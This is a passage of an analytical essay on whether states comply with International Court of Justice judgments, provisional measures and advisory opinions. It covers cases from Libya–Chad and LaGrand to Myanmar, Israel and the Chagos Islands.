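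The observers went home in June. Libyan nationals and Libyan-backed Chadian rebels were later reported in the strip. Paulson, quoted by Webb, thought Libya might have felt more pressure to stay out if the world had praised it for accepting the judgment. A mission of a few weeks can confirm that an army has left, but it cannot check whether the army later returns.

El Salvador and Honduras had also fought a war, in 1969, and they too brought their dispute to the Court by agreement. In 1992 the judges gave Honduras about 300 square kilometres of disputed land and access to the Pacific, and gave El Salvador 140 square kilometres and two of three islands. The two states then had to mark the line largely by themselves. Demarcation agreements failed repeatedly, and Honduras complained to the UN Secretary-General in 2000. In September 2002, one day before the ten-year limit expired, El Salvador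 applied for revision of the judgment, and the Court rejected the application in 2003. The surveyors finished in 2006, 14 years after the judgment. Paulson suspected that El Salvador was not acting in good faith, but he allowed that both states might be at fault or that honest negotiations had failed.

In 2014 the Court drew a sea boundary between Peru and Chile that gave neither all it had asked for. Peru gained a large area of ocean, while Chile kept the rich fishing grounds near the coast. The judges left the parties to work out the exact coordinates. According to Webb, both governments rejected parts of the judgment, but they set up a joint commission to deal with the sensitive points and agreed on the coordinates in about two months. It surely helped that no army had to move and no village changed hands. Webb grades the result as partial compliance. That seems a little harsh, since both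 states now use the line, though they still disagree about a tiny triangle of land where it meets the coast.

### Colombia, Kenya and Thailand

In November 2012 the Court confirmed that Colombia owned San Andrés and several other Caribbean islands, but gave Nicaragua much of the surrounding sea, which Colombia had long treated as its own. Eight days later Colombia withdrew from the Pact of Bogotá, the 1948 treaty by which many American states accept the Court's jurisdiction over their disputes. The withdrawal took a year to take effect, and Nicaragua filed two more cases in that time, the second one day before the deadline. The Court accepted jurisdiction over both, and one led to the 2022 judgment on interference with Nicaraguan vessels. The withdrawal does protect Colombia from new cases under the Pact.

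Colombia also raised an objection based on its constitution, which allows changes to the national borders only through a treaty approved by Congress. In 2014 the Constitutional Court held that the 2012 judgment could not take effect inside the country without such a treaty. International law does not accept domestic rules as an excuse for breaking an obligation, so the objection has little force against Nicaragua. It matters a great deal within Colombia, though, because a president who wanted to comply would need Congress to approve giving up sea that most Colombians regard as theirs.

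Kenya took part in the early stages of Somalia's case, boycotted the hearings in March 2021 and withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction a few weeks before the judgment that October. The judges drew the sea boundary much closer to Somalia's proposed line than to Kenya's. Kenya maintains that its original boundary is still valid, and Webb counts the case as non-compliance based on what Kenya has said. Those statements do not show how much Kenya has disobeyed the judgment in practice, for example by licensing oil companies, sending patrols or letting its boats fish on Somalia's side of the line.

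The dispute between Cambodia and Thailand over the temple of Preah Vihear is the oldest of these cases. In 1962 the Court decided that the temple stood on Cambodian territory and that Thailand had to withdraw its soldiers and guards. Thailand did so within weeks, under protest. The judgment covered the temple and its vicinity but did not define the vicinity's limits. When UNESCO listed the temple as a Cambodian World Heritage site in 2008, the two armies began to fight over the surrounding land. Cambodia asked the Court to interpret the 1962 judgment, and in 2013 the Court held that the whole promontory was Cambodian.

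In June 2025 Cambodia said it would take four places on the border other than Preah Vihear to the Court. Thailand refused, since it no longer accepts the Court's jurisdiction. In July the two countries fought for five days along their border, including around Preah Vihear. Dozens of people died and hundreds of thousands fled, and heavy fighting broke out again in December. The fighting does not prove that Thailand disobeyed the judgments of 1962 and 2013, which covered only a few square kilometres along a border more than 800 kilometres long.

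### Guyana and Venezuela

Venezuela claims the Essequibo, the western two-thirds of Guyana. An arbitral tribunal awarded most of the area to Britain, then the colonial power, on 3 October 1899. Surveyors from both sides marked the line, and in 1905 the parties formally accepted it, according to Guyana's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *127th Anniversary of the Arbitral Award of 3 October 1899* (2026). In 1962 Venezuela declared the award void, relying on a memorandum in which one of its lawyers in the 1899 arbitration alleged a backroom deal. Guyana's lawyers say nothing corroborates the allegation.

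Guyana took the case to the Court in 2018. On 1 December 2023, two days before a Venezuelan referendum on annexing the Essequibo, the Court issued provisional measures ordering Venezuela not to alter Guyana's control of the territory. Venezuela held the referendum and then passed a law making the Essequibo one of its states. On 1 May 2025 the Court ordered it not to hold elections there. Venezuela rejected the order and elected a governor for the claimed state later that month, at polling stations on its own side of the border. Guyana still governs the territory despite Venezuela's defiance of the Court.

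Venezuela took part in the May 2026 hearings but said this did not amount to recognising the Court's jurisdiction, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Again Rejects Guyana Border Court* (2026), an article by the outlet's automated AI newsroom. Jamaica Observer's *Guyana reaffirms confidence in International Court of Justice* (2026) reports that Guyana expects a ruling early in 2027. On the anniversary of the 1899 award in October 2026, the acting president, Delcy Rodríguez, repeated that Venezuela would not endorse it and wants direct negotiations under a 1966 agreement instead, according to ABC Color's *Venezuela reitera su rechazo al laudo de hace 127 años* (2026). If the Court upholds the 1899 line, Venezuela would mainly have to repeal its law and stop holding elections for the area. It would have no troops to withdraw and perhaps no pillars to build.

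### Gabon and Equatorial Guinea

Gabon and Equatorial Guinea jointly asked the Court which legal titles applied to their dispute over their land and sea boundaries and three islets, Mbanié, Cocotiers and Conga, in waters that may hold oil. On 19 May 2025 the judges found for Equatorial Guinea on the islets. They also held that the 1900 convention between France and Spain governs the land border, and that a 1974 document Gabon relied on is not a binding treaty. They did not draw a boundary line, and the two states still have to negotiate their sea boundary.

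The African Union appointed an envoy in March 2026 to help Gabon and Equatorial Guinea carry out the judgment. On 28 July they signed an agreement in Addis Ababa that set up a joint body for consultation and mediation, according to allAfrica's *Le Gabon et la Guinée équatoriale signent un accord sur un contentieux* (2026). Gabon suspended the process the next day. Gabon Media Time's *Affaire Mbanié* (2026) reports that Gabon accused Equatorial Guinea of presenting the agreement as Gabon's acceptance of a border that nobody had yet drawn, and demanded that Equatorial Guinea withdraw the statements and give guarantees of good faith.

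Gabon and Equatorial Guinea still have territory to trade. Gabon says the 1900 line would give it land around the towns of Ebebiyin and Mongomo, which Equatorial Guinea now governs, according to Infobae's *Gabón y Guinea Ecuatorial firman un acuerdo para zanjar su disputa territorial* (2026). If so, each state would have to give up territory it holds or claims, and Gabon has good reason to insist on settling the islets and the land border together.

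### Does follow-up machinery cause compliance?

| Dispute | How it reached the Court | Follow-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya and Chad | Joint agreement | UN observers | Troops out in under four months |
| El Salvador and Honduras | Joint agreement | Joint border commission | Demarcation took 14 years |
| Gabon and Equatorial Guinea | Joint agreement | African Union envoy | Gabon suspended the process |
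| Cameroon and Nigeria | Earlier consent | UN-chaired commission, Greentree Agreement | Troops out in under four years, last pillars missing |
| Peru and Chile | Earlier consent | Joint commission | Coordinates agreed in about two months |
| Nicaragua and Colombia | Earlier consent | None | Colombia resists |
| Somalia and Kenya | Earlier consent | None | Kenya rejects the line |
| Cambodia and Thailand | Earlier consent | Joint border commission, decades later | Thailand left the temple, border fighting in 2025 |

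In every case where a judgment was carried out with help, the losing state had agreed to that help. Colombia and Kenya, which rejected their judgments outright, have no implementation body with the winning state. Comparing the two groups would therefore exaggerate what commissions achieve, because a government that agrees to one has usually already decided not to fight the judgment. Commissions and mediation also fail when states are unwilling to settle. Venezuela and Guyana had a mixed commission from 1966, followed by decades of UN mediation, and neither produced an agreement, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Guyana, Venezuela, and the Essequibo*. Peru and Chile both wanted to move on, and they carried out their judgment without an outside chair.

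Kim's *Facing a Blow to Sovereignty, Why Comply* offers a different explanation, based on comparing Nigeria's compliance with Colombia's refusal. It argues that a state finds it hard to reject a judgment that rests on a precise earlier treaty which binds it. This fits Libya's quick withdrawal, since the 1955 treaty was clear, and the slow work in Central America, where the judges had to rely on Spanish colonial records. Gabon's case fits less well so far, because the 1900 convention is precise too. Nigeria also had both a clear treaty and a UN-chaired commission, while Colombia had neither, so comparing the two cases can't show which of these mattered.

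Nigeria's own conduct over time is better evidence. The Mixed Commission had existed for almost two years when Nigeria missed the 2004 deadline, so a neutral chair alone was not enough. Nigerian troops left nine weeks after the Greentree Agreement added fixed dates, outside witnesses and guarantees for residents. Both presidents were the same as in 2002, but Obasanjo's position had changed. In May 2006 the Nigerian Senate had blocked a constitutional amendment that would have let him run for a third term, so he could make an unpopular handover without risking defeat at the polls.

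That explanation does not cover what happened after Obasanjo left office in 2007. In November of that year gunmen killed 21 Cameroonian soldiers in Bakassi, and the Nigerian Senate declared the transfer illegal. In July 2008 a federal court in Abuja ordered the government to delay the handover. Obasanjo's successor, Umaru Yar'Adua, had not signed the Greentree Agreement and could have used any of these events to justify a delay. His government handed over the rest of the peninsula on the agreed day, at a ceremony moved to the Nigerian city of Calabar for safety.

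## Did states obey provisional measures more once the ICJ declared them binding?

States probably obeyed provisional measures somewhat more after the ICJ declared them binding, but the evidence is too thin to show that legal status was the reason. The Court's final judgments have always bound the losing state, so there are no earlier, non-binding judgments to compare them with. Provisional measures come closer to allowing such a comparison, because lawyers disagreed for half a century about whether states had to obey them before the Court ruled in LaGrand (Germany v. United States), on 27 June 2001, that they did.

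### The LaGrand case

In 1984 an Arizona court sentenced two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, to death for a killing during an attempted bank robbery. The American authorities had not told them, as the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations requires, that they could ask the German consulate for help. Arizona executed Karl in February 1999. Germany sued the United States on 2 March, the day before Walter's execution date. Within a day and without a hearing, the Court ordered that the United States "should take all measures at its disposal" to keep him alive until the final decision. The State Department forwarded the order to Arizona's governor without comment. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the US Supreme Court, told the justices that such orders were not binding. Arizona executed Walter that evening.

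The English text of Article 41 uses the words "indicate", "ought to be taken" and "suggested", which made it easier for the United States to treat the measures as advice. The equally authentic French text refers to measures that "doivent être prises", or must be taken. Germany continued its case after the execution, which gave the judges a reason to choose between the two texts.

The judges chose the meaning that fitted the article's purpose. Provisional measures exist so that a state cannot destroy the rights in dispute before the Court has ruled on them, and an order that a state may ignore would not prevent that. The drafters had preferred "indicate" to "order" because the Court had no means of enforcement, but the judges thought an order could create a duty even if the Court could not enforce it. By 13 votes to two, they found that the United States had breached the 1999 order. They said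 it could have done much more, such as asking the governor for a temporary stay, but did not say it had to guarantee Walter LaGrand's survival.

The 2001 LaGrand ruling interpreted a text that had not changed since 1945, so in law the earlier orders had been binding all along. After the ruling, however, a government could no longer credibly claim that it was free to disobey. Even this change may have been modest. *The LaGrand effect* (Saengkrai and Yüksel, 2026) notes that Article 41 had been disputed more in academic writing than in diplomacy, and that the result was largely predictable because other international tribunals had already moved the same way. If most governments already assumed that the orders were binding, LaGrand would have made little difference to their conduct.

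### The record before and after 2001

Constanze Schulte was broadly satisfied with how states carried out final judgments but found the record on provisional measures "far from satisfactory", according to *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025). The best-known early orders support her view. In 1951 the Court told Iran to let the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company continue under its existing management, but Iran refused and took over the business. In 1972 it told Iceland not to enforce its new 50-mile fishing limit against British and West German boats, but Icelandic patrols kept cutting the trawlers' nets. Iran ignored the December 1979 order to free the American hostages in Tehran and held most of them until January 1981.

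In April 1993, after Bosnia sued, the Court ordered Yugoslavia, which then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro, to do everything in its power to prevent genocide in Bosnia. Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. In 2007 the Court held that Serbia had disobeyed its 1993 orders by failing to use its influence over those forces.

Writers often say that states have obeyed about half of the orders issued since 2001. Garay and colleagues quote an estimate that compliance was "hovering around 50% but decreasing in recent years". The estimate comes from a post by the lawyer Matei Alexianu on the blog EJIL: Talk! in November 2023. Beamguard, in *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads*, attributes the same figure to "scholars", but the footnote cites only Alexianu's post. Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026) also gives about 50%. The figure therefore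 rests largely on one person's count, made before the Court issued any order on Gaza. None of the three articles explains whether he graded whole orders or separate measures, or how he treated partial compliance.

*State Compliance with Provisional Measures Orders of the ICJ* (Vosloo, 2024) provides a better basis for checking the claim. This public dataset, made for a Leiden University master's thesis on the impact of LaGrand, covers 1947 to the end of 2023. Other researchers can recode its entries, but it also stops just before the first Gaza order.

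Recoding matters because there are so few cases. Saengkrai and Yüksel count 33 cases before 2001 in which a state asked for provisional measures, and 27 afterwards. The Court ordered at least one measure in 13 of the earlier cases (39.4%) and 18 of the later ones (66.7%). The clearest example of obedience among the 13 is Burkina Faso and Mali, which pulled back their troops after a 1986 order. Two more are arguable. In 2002 the Court found that Cameroon had not proved that Nigeria breached a 1996 order over their border. The United States had stopped mining Nicaragua's harbours by the time of the 1984 order against it, but kept supporting the rebels there.

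In the table, "about half" means that states obeyed in nine of the 18 later cases. A few cases on each side are then regraded. The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one shown (Fisher's exact test).

| Assumption | Before LaGrand | After LaGrand | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Burkina Faso and Mali obeyed before 2001 | 1 of 13 (8%) | 9 of 18 (50%) | 2% |
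| One arguable early case counts as obedience | 2 of 13 (15%) | 9 of 18 (50%) | 7% |
| Both arguable early cases count as obedience | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 18 (50%) | 16% |
| Two later cases also count as disobedience | 3 of 13 (23%) | 7 of 18 (39%) | 45% |

Regrading four of the 31 cases can turn a fairly convincing improvement into one that could easily be luck. The later compliance rate is still higher in every row, so a modest improvement is more likely than none.

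Compliance with final judgments offers a rough check on whether the improvement was specific to provisional measures, because judgments were always binding and LaGrand cannot have affected them. Garay and colleagues report that Paulson found full compliance with 80% of the judgments from 1946 to 1987 and 60% of those from 1987 to 2004. Webb's more recent count gives 38%. If states complied less with judgments while complying more with provisional measures, general goodwill towards the Court cannot explain the second trend, and LaGrand becomes a more plausible cause. But the researchers used different tests and the periods don't line up with 2001, when LaGrand was decided, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

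### What else changed after 2001

The orders also changed, which could have raised or lowered compliance regardless of their legal status. Saengkrai and Yüksel split every request up to the end of 2024 into its separate items, 252 in all, and recorded what the Court did with each, but not whether states complied. States asked for provisional measures in 33% of cases before 2001 and 42% after, a difference that could be due to chance. The rise in the average number of items they requested per case, from 2.8 to 5.9, was clearer.

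The Court became more careful with what it granted after 2001. In cases that involved neither fighting nor danger to life, the probability that it granted a requested item in full fell by about 15 percentage points, and the probability that it refused one rose by about 30. In cases about armed hostilities, it granted more items in part, often by narrowing what a state had to do or by placing a duty on both sides when the applicant had wanted it only for the other. Before 2001 the Court added 23 measures that nobody had requested, and afterwards it added ten.

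Narrower orders are usually easier to obey, so if the Court now asks for less, compliance may have risen without any government feeling more bound than before. The judges may also have become cautious because they knew that their orders were binding, as seven of them said in a 2008 dissent. If so, LaGrand would have improved compliance indirectly, by making the orders narrower. Saengkrai and Yüksel call their results correlations and mention other possible causes, including specialised law firms that routinely ask for provisional measures and governments that learned from earlier cases.

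The growing share of cases about armed conflict probably had the opposite effect. Five of the 13 cases with measures before 2001 arose from fighting, in Nicaragua, on the Burkina Faso–Mali border, in Bosnia, on the Cameroon–Nigeria border and in Congo. From 2001 to 2019, three of 11 did: Georgia's case against Russia, Ukraine's first case against Russia, and Cambodia's case about Preah Vihear. From 2020 to 2024, five of seven did, if the Myanmar army's campaign against the Rohingya counts as armed conflict. The other four were the two cases between Armenia and Azerbaijan, Ukraine's second case against Russia, and South Africa's case against Israel.

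Part of the reason is inaction by the UN Security Council. Beamguard, again citing Alexianu's 2023 post, links 15 of 26 recent provisional measures to the Council's paralysis or lack of interest. A state that cannot get the Council to stop a war can still ask the Court, so the new cases are harder than the old ones. Neither the better record of the 2000s and 2010s nor the fall in compliance since about 2020 shows whether LaGrand made states more likely to obey.

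### Orders that states obeyed

The closest contrast with LaGrand is Pakistan's response to a 2017 order. Pakistan had sentenced Kulbhushan Jadhav, an Indian, to death, and the Court told it to take all measures at its disposal to ensure that he was not executed before the final decision, almost the same words it had used for Walter LaGrand. Pakistan did not execute Jadhav. It gave India consular access only after the 2019 judgment, but the 2017 order had not required that.

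These two cases suggest that a clear duty helped, but their circumstances also differed. Arizona was hours from an execution that the federal government said it could not stop, while Pakistan's central government controlled Jadhav's fate and could wait without losing much. The United States' own record after 2001 was mixed. No state executed the three men named in a 2003 order in Mexico's Avena case before the court gave its judgment, but Texas executed José Medellín in 2008 despite a later order.

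Australia obeyed an order that concerned its intelligence service. In December 2013 its agents raided the Canberra office of a lawyer working for Timor-Leste in an oil and gas arbitration against Australia, and took documents and data. In March 2014 the Court ordered Australia to keep the material sealed, not to use it against Timor-Leste and not to interfere with the country's communications with its lawyers. Australia sealed the documents and returned them in 2015, after the Court changed the order to allow it, and Timor-Leste dropped the case. The Australian attorney-general had already promised the judges that officials working on the arbitration would not see the material, so the order required only a little more than he had offered.

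In both cases a government controlled the person or the documents, the order required one specific thing, and compliance was easy to check. The state could also obey and still win the case later. A state at war has to give up much more, possibly territory or a military advantage that it could not recover even if it won the case.

### Russia and Azerbaijan

Ukraine sued Russia two days after the full-scale invasion of February 2022. It argued that Russia had falsely accused it of genocide in its eastern regions and was using the accusation to justify the war. On 16 March, the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations and make sure that forces under its control or influence did the same. It also told both sides not to make the dispute worse. Gapsa (2022) was surprised that the judges did not require Russia to report on its compliance, and suspected that they expected Russia to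 disobey. Russia disobeyed the order, and the war has continued.

The Court never ruled on whether Russia had breached this order. In February 2024 it decided that it had no jurisdiction over Ukraine's claims about the invasion itself, so it did not address the consequences of Russia's disobedience. By then Russia had ignored the binding order for almost two years. Völkerrechtsblog's *When Does the Obligation to Comply with Provisional Measures End?* argues that the duty to suspend the operations probably lapsed with that judgment, though the duty not to aggravate the dispute probably survived. Scholars disagree about whether the Court could have ruled on the breach anyway, given that its power to issue provisional measures comes from the Statute, which Russia had accepted, rather than from consent to the particular case.

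Two days earlier, in Ukraine's older case, the Court had found that Russia violated a 2017 order. The order barred Russia from restricting the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars, and barred both sides from aggravating the dispute. The judges found that Ukraine had not proved that Russia's ban on the Mejlis was discriminatory under the convention against racial discrimination, but held that keeping the ban violated the order. They also held that the 2022 invasion violated the order by aggravating the dispute. A state must therefore obey provisional measures even if its conduct later turns out not to have broken the treaty.

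Azerbaijan responded to an order of 22 February 2023 as Russia had, on a smaller scale. The Court had told it to ensure free movement along the only road linking Armenia to the ethnic Armenians of Nagorno-Karabakh, an enclave inside Azerbaijan. Baghdassarian (2023) found in *Provisional Measures at the ICJ in the Cases of Armenia and Azerbaijan* that the blockade of 120,000 people was unchanged 43 days later. In September Azerbaijan took the enclave by force, and almost all of its Armenian residents fled.

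### South Africa v. Israel

South Africa sued Israel under the Genocide Convention in December 2023, over its war in Gaza after the Hamas attacks of 7 October. On 26 January 2024 the Court ordered Israel to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts, to prevent and punish incitement, to let in humanitarian aid and to preserve evidence. At least 15 of the 17 judges voted for each measure. The Court did not rule on whether Israel had committed genocide. To order the measures, it needed only to find that it probably had jurisdiction, that the rights South Africa wanted to protect were plausible, and that there was an urgent risk of irreparable harm.

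Two weeks earlier, on 13 January, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had said, "Nobody will stop us – not The Hague" (The Journal, 2024). The Court added measures on aid in March, and on 24 May it ordered Israel to halt its offensive in the southern governorate of Rafah. That instruction ended with a clause about conditions of life that could destroy the Palestinian group. Israel read the clause to mean that it had to stop only operations with that effect. It said its operations had no such effect and continued them.

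Garay and colleagues conclude that Israel, like Russia and Myanmar, has largely ignored the Court's orders. The Court has not yet decided whether Israel breached them, because the case is still pending. Israel can dispute some of the accusations because most of the measures are general. An order to take "all measures within its power" does not specify what an army must do on a particular day, and Israel rejects the premise that it is committing genocide. This defence is much harder to make for the measures on aid, because outside observers can count trucks and crossing points.

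### The Gambia v. Myanmar

In 2017 Myanmar's army carried out massacres, rapes and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the western state of Rakhine, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. The Gambia sued in November 2019. It had no direct connection to the events, so it relied on the interest that all parties to the Genocide Convention have in seeing it observed. On 23 January 2020 the Court ordered Myanmar to prevent genocidal acts, control its forces and preserve evidence. Myanmar also had to report on its compliance within four months, and then every six months until the final decision.

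Myanmar filed all twelve reports due by January 2026, almost 1,600 pages in total. The military kept filing them after its February 2021 coup removed the government that had defended the case. But in its final judgment of 19 November 2026, the Court found that Myanmar had breached the order by failing to preserve evidence, according to the law firm Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026). States evidently find it much easier to file reports than to carry out the measures. According to Völkerrechtsblog, compliance with reporting duties has been 100% since 2001, compared with about half for the measures themselves.

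The Court found, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide. It had never before found that a state had done so. The majority looked at all the evidence together, including hate speech, the selective destruction of Rohingya villages, sexual violence and attacks on children, and concluded that an intent to destroy a substantial part of the group was "the only reasonable inference". The dissenting judges thought that the majority had not ruled out other explanations, such as a campaign to drive the Rohingya out, and had in effect lowered the standard of proof. The Court also found that Myanmar had failed to prevent and punish genocide and had never passed the laws that the Genocide Convention requires.

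Myanmar must now end the continuing breaches, allow the Rohingya to return safely, reunite families and pay compensation for what it cannot restore. It must report on its compliance within two years. Even a willing government would struggle, because the Arakan Army, an ethnic armed group, now controls most of Rakhine. Human Rights Watch (2026) accuses the Arakan Army of subjecting Rohingya to forced labour and arbitrary detention, and says that the military is still committing war crimes against them. Min Aung Hlaing, the general who led the 2021 coup, became president after elections in December 2025 and January 2026 that Human Rights Watch calls fraudulent.

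Before the judgment, US officials tried to pressure the Court and its judges over the legal threshold for genocide, according to Human Rights Watch. That threshold will also matter in South Africa's case against Israel. Eleven other states had intervened to argue about the meaning of the Genocide Convention, and the Court's interpretation of the points they raised now binds them too. The ruling against Myanmar is a harder test of compliance than the reparations Uganda owed Congo, because Myanmar would have to change laws, prosecute its own officers and take back people its army expelled.

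### Reporting duties and the new Article 78

Since 1978, Article 78 of the Rules of Court has allowed the judges to "request information" about how the parties are implementing provisional measures. They have used this power to require reports in some cases, including Georgia v. Russia in 2008 (JURIST, *Will Myanmar Comply with Provisional Measures in Gambia v. Myanmar?*, 2020). In 2017 the legal scholar Massimo Lando proposed a proper monitoring system. In 2020 the Court adopted a more limited one, giving itself the power to appoint a committee of three judges to examine the information it receives and recommend what to do.

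The reports remained confidential, except for the correspondence from the 1970s Icelandic fisheries cases, which the Court printed only in 1975, once the cases were over. On 17 December 2025 the Court amended Article 78, with effect from 2 February 2026. Under the new text, it may ask the parties to report, by a set deadline, on the measures they have taken. It must then publish the report, or parts of it, "as soon as possible" after hearing the parties' views, though the judges can decide not to publish if a party objects.

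On 12 January 2026, before the rule took effect, the judges released all of Myanmar's reports and The Gambia's comments as hearings opened in The Gambia v. Myanmar. Neither side objected, so the case did not show how the Court will treat a government that wants to keep its report secret. Völkerrechtsblog notes that the Court has never published a party's written pleadings against its express objection. If the judges treat reports the same way, a state could avoid publicity by refusing, and the states with the most to hide would be the most likely to refuse.

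Publishing states' compliance reports could help in a case like Myanmar's, because journalists and human rights groups can compare what the government says with what they see. It would not have helped with Russia in 2022, because the Court did not ask for a report. A government may also write a vaguer report if it knows the public will read it. The law of the sea tribunal in Hamburg already publishes compliance reports during its cases, sometimes immediately, so comparing the two courts should eventually show whether publicity makes reports worse.

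### What a disobeyed order can still do

States keep asking for provisional measures that they expect their opponents to ignore. *Why the ICJ's Provisional Measures Matter Even If Israel Doesn't Immediately Comply* (Alexianu 2024) names three uses for them. An order gives other governments and domestic courts something to cite, shows the parties how the judges see the case, and restates the rules that the fighting has put in doubt. After the order against Russia, large majorities in the UN General Assembly passed two resolutions that referred to it. Alexianu acknowledges that this pressure did not stop the war, but he expected it to have more effect on Israel, which cares about its reputation and depends on Western allies. That has so far proved too optimistic, as the Rafah offensive went ahead four months later despite a more specific order.

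Israel took some steps before the Court issued its order. On the eve of the January 2024 hearings, its attorney general warned that calls to harm civilians could be a crime, and the government declassified documents meant to show that it had tried to protect them. The lawsuit probably prompted both steps, which were easy for Israel to take. An order can also be useful in other courts. Dutch human rights groups that were suing to stop deliveries of aircraft parts to Israel could cite the order against Israel as proof that their government knew of the risk. The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company similarly relied on the order Britain won against Iran in 1951 when it went to national courts to stop others from moving oil that it claimed to own. That was fifty years before the Court declared such orders binding, so at least some of their influence does not depend on their legal status.

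LaGrand did let a state that wins provisional measures ask the Court to rule on whether the other side disobeyed them. The judges have since found breaches by the United States, Uganda, Nicaragua, Serbia, Russia and Myanmar. The finding that Russia breached the 2017 order, in a case brought by Ukraine, was the Court's first against Russia, although Ukraine lost most of the rest of that case. Saengkrai and Yüksel think this gives applicants a reason to request measures that they expect the other side to break. At the early stage, applicants need to show only that their rights are plausible, and if the Court has jurisdiction, the breach can bring a ruling against the other side even when the main claim fails.

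Rulings that a state broke provisional measures have had light consequences so far. When Nicaragua broke a 2011 order in its border dispute with Costa Rica, Costa Rica had to return to the Court for a second order. In 2015 the Court declared that Nicaragua had violated the first order but refused to make it pay Costa Rica's costs for the extra proceedings. Four judges disagreed, saying that a state should pay when its disobedience makes a new hearing necessary.

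## What do states do with advisory opinions that bind no one?

When the ICJ finds in an advisory opinion that a state must give something up, the state usually refuses, at least for many years. The clearest exception is a 1999 opinion, which a treaty had made decisive in advance. States carry out most final judgments at least in part, but this difference may not be due to binding force. UN bodies often ask for an opinion because one side would never agree to a trial, and the state might also have refused to carry out a judgment in the same dispute.

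An advisory opinion imposes no duty of its own, so the table applies a looser test than compliance and records whether states did what the judges thought existing law required. It covers five opinions in which the judges said what particular states had to do.

| Opinion | What the law required, in the Court's view | General Assembly's follow-up | What the states did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain Expenses, 1962 | Members must share the cost of two UN forces | Accepted the opinion | The Soviet Union and France still refused to pay |
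| Cumaraswamy, 1999 | Malaysia must respect a UN expert's immunity | None, as another UN body had asked | A Malaysian court struck out a lawsuit in 2000 |
| Wall, 2004 | Israel must dismantle its barrier in occupied territory | Demanded compliance, created a damage register | Israel kept building and moved some sections |
| Chagos, 2019 | The United Kingdom must end its administration | Set a six-month deadline | The United Kingdom signed a treaty in 2025 but has not ratified it |
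| Occupied Palestinian territory, 2024 | Israel must end its presence | Set a 12-month deadline | Israel stayed and approved more settlement homes |

### The West Bank barrier and the occupation

In 2002 Israel began building a barrier of fences and concrete walls to stop suicide bombers from the West Bank, which it has occupied since 1967. Most of the route runs inside the West Bank instead of along the 1949 armistice line. In December 2003 the General Assembly asked the Court about the legal consequences of the barrier. Israel submitted a written statement disputing the Court's power to answer and did not attend the hearings. On 9 July 2004 the judges held, by 14 votes to one, that the sections inside occupied territory broke international law. They said Israel was obliged to stop building those sections, take them down and pay for the damage.

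Eleven days after the Court's 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied West Bank, the UN General Assembly voted 150 to six to demand that Israel comply. In 2006 it created a register in Vienna of Palestinians' losses from the wall, which has collected tens of thousands of claims, but no body exists yet to pay them. Israel rejected the opinion and kept building, and by the early 2020s it had finished roughly two thirds of the planned 710 kilometres.

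Israel moved parts of the barrier, but mainly because of its own Supreme Court. On 30 June 2004, nine days before the ICJ gave its opinion, the Israeli judges annulled about 30 kilometres of the route north-west of Jerusalem in the Beit Sourik case. They accepted that the army could build on occupied land for security reasons, but found that the harm to the villagers was out of proportion to the security gained. In the Mara'abe case in September 2005, they discussed the ICJ's opinion at length. They gave weight to its reading of the law but rejected its conclusion, arguing that the ICJ had lacked the full facts about the threat to Israelis. They still ordered the government to reconsider the route around the settlement of Alfei Menashe. They made a similar order for the village of Bil'in in 2007, and the army moved the fence there in 2011.

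The route that the ICJ examined would have cut off about a sixth of the West Bank, and the later one cuts off about a tenth. The opinion cannot have caused the Beit Sourik ruling, which came before it, although the pending case may have put some pressure on Israel. In February 2004, just before the ICJ's hearings, Israel began to take down a stretch of the barrier near Baqa al-Sharqiya. The Israeli government carried out binding rulings from its own court but rejected the ICJ's non-binding opinion on the barrier. This seems to show that binding force makes states more likely to comply, but the Israeli judges also asked for much less. They only required changes to the route and never ruled out a barrier on occupied land.

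In December 2022 the Assembly asked a wider question, about the legal consequences of the occupation as a whole. On 19 July 2024 the judges held, by 11 votes to four, that Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful and had to end as rapidly as possible. They also held, by 14 votes to one, that Israel had to stop new settlement and evacuate the settlers. In September 2024 the Assembly gave Israel 12 months to leave, by 124 votes to 14 with 43 abstentions. This demand went much further than the one in 2004 and won a smaller majority. Prime Minister Netanyahu rejected the opinion, and Israel had not withdrawn when the deadline passed. A month before the deadline, Israeli planners had approved about 3,400 homes in E1, an area east of Jerusalem where building would largely separate the northern West Bank from the south.

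### The Chagos Islands

The United Kingdom governed the Chagos Archipelago in the Indian Ocean as part of its colony of Mauritius until 1965, when it detached the islands so that the United States could build a military base on the largest, Diego Garcia. Mauritius became independent without them in 1968, and by 1973 the British had removed all the inhabitants or stopped them from returning. Mauritius could not sue at the ICJ, because the British acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction excludes disputes with Commonwealth countries. Arbitrators under the law of the sea convention ruled in 2015 that they had no jurisdiction to decide sovereignty over the islands. In 2017 Mauritius instead got the General Assembly to ask the Court for an advisory opinion, by 94 votes to 15 with 65 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly* video archive.

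The ICJ gave its advisory opinion on the Chagos Archipelago on 25 February 2019. *Legal Consequences of the Separation of the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius* (2019), the Court's summary of the opinion, recounts that the Mauritian premier had asked for a lease in 1965 and that British ministers were prepared to detach the islands by force if he did not agree. The judges found that the colony had not freely consented to the detachment. By 13 votes to one, they held that the decolonisation of Mauritius was incomplete and that the United Kingdom had to end its administration of the islands "as rapidly as possible".

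The United Kingdom argued that the Court was judging a dispute between two states without the consent of one of them. The judges replied that the Assembly had asked for help with its own work on decolonisation, and that giving it was not the same as deciding the dispute, even if the two states disagreed about the law. The distinction makes little difference in practice, because the answer to the Assembly's question largely determined who was right.

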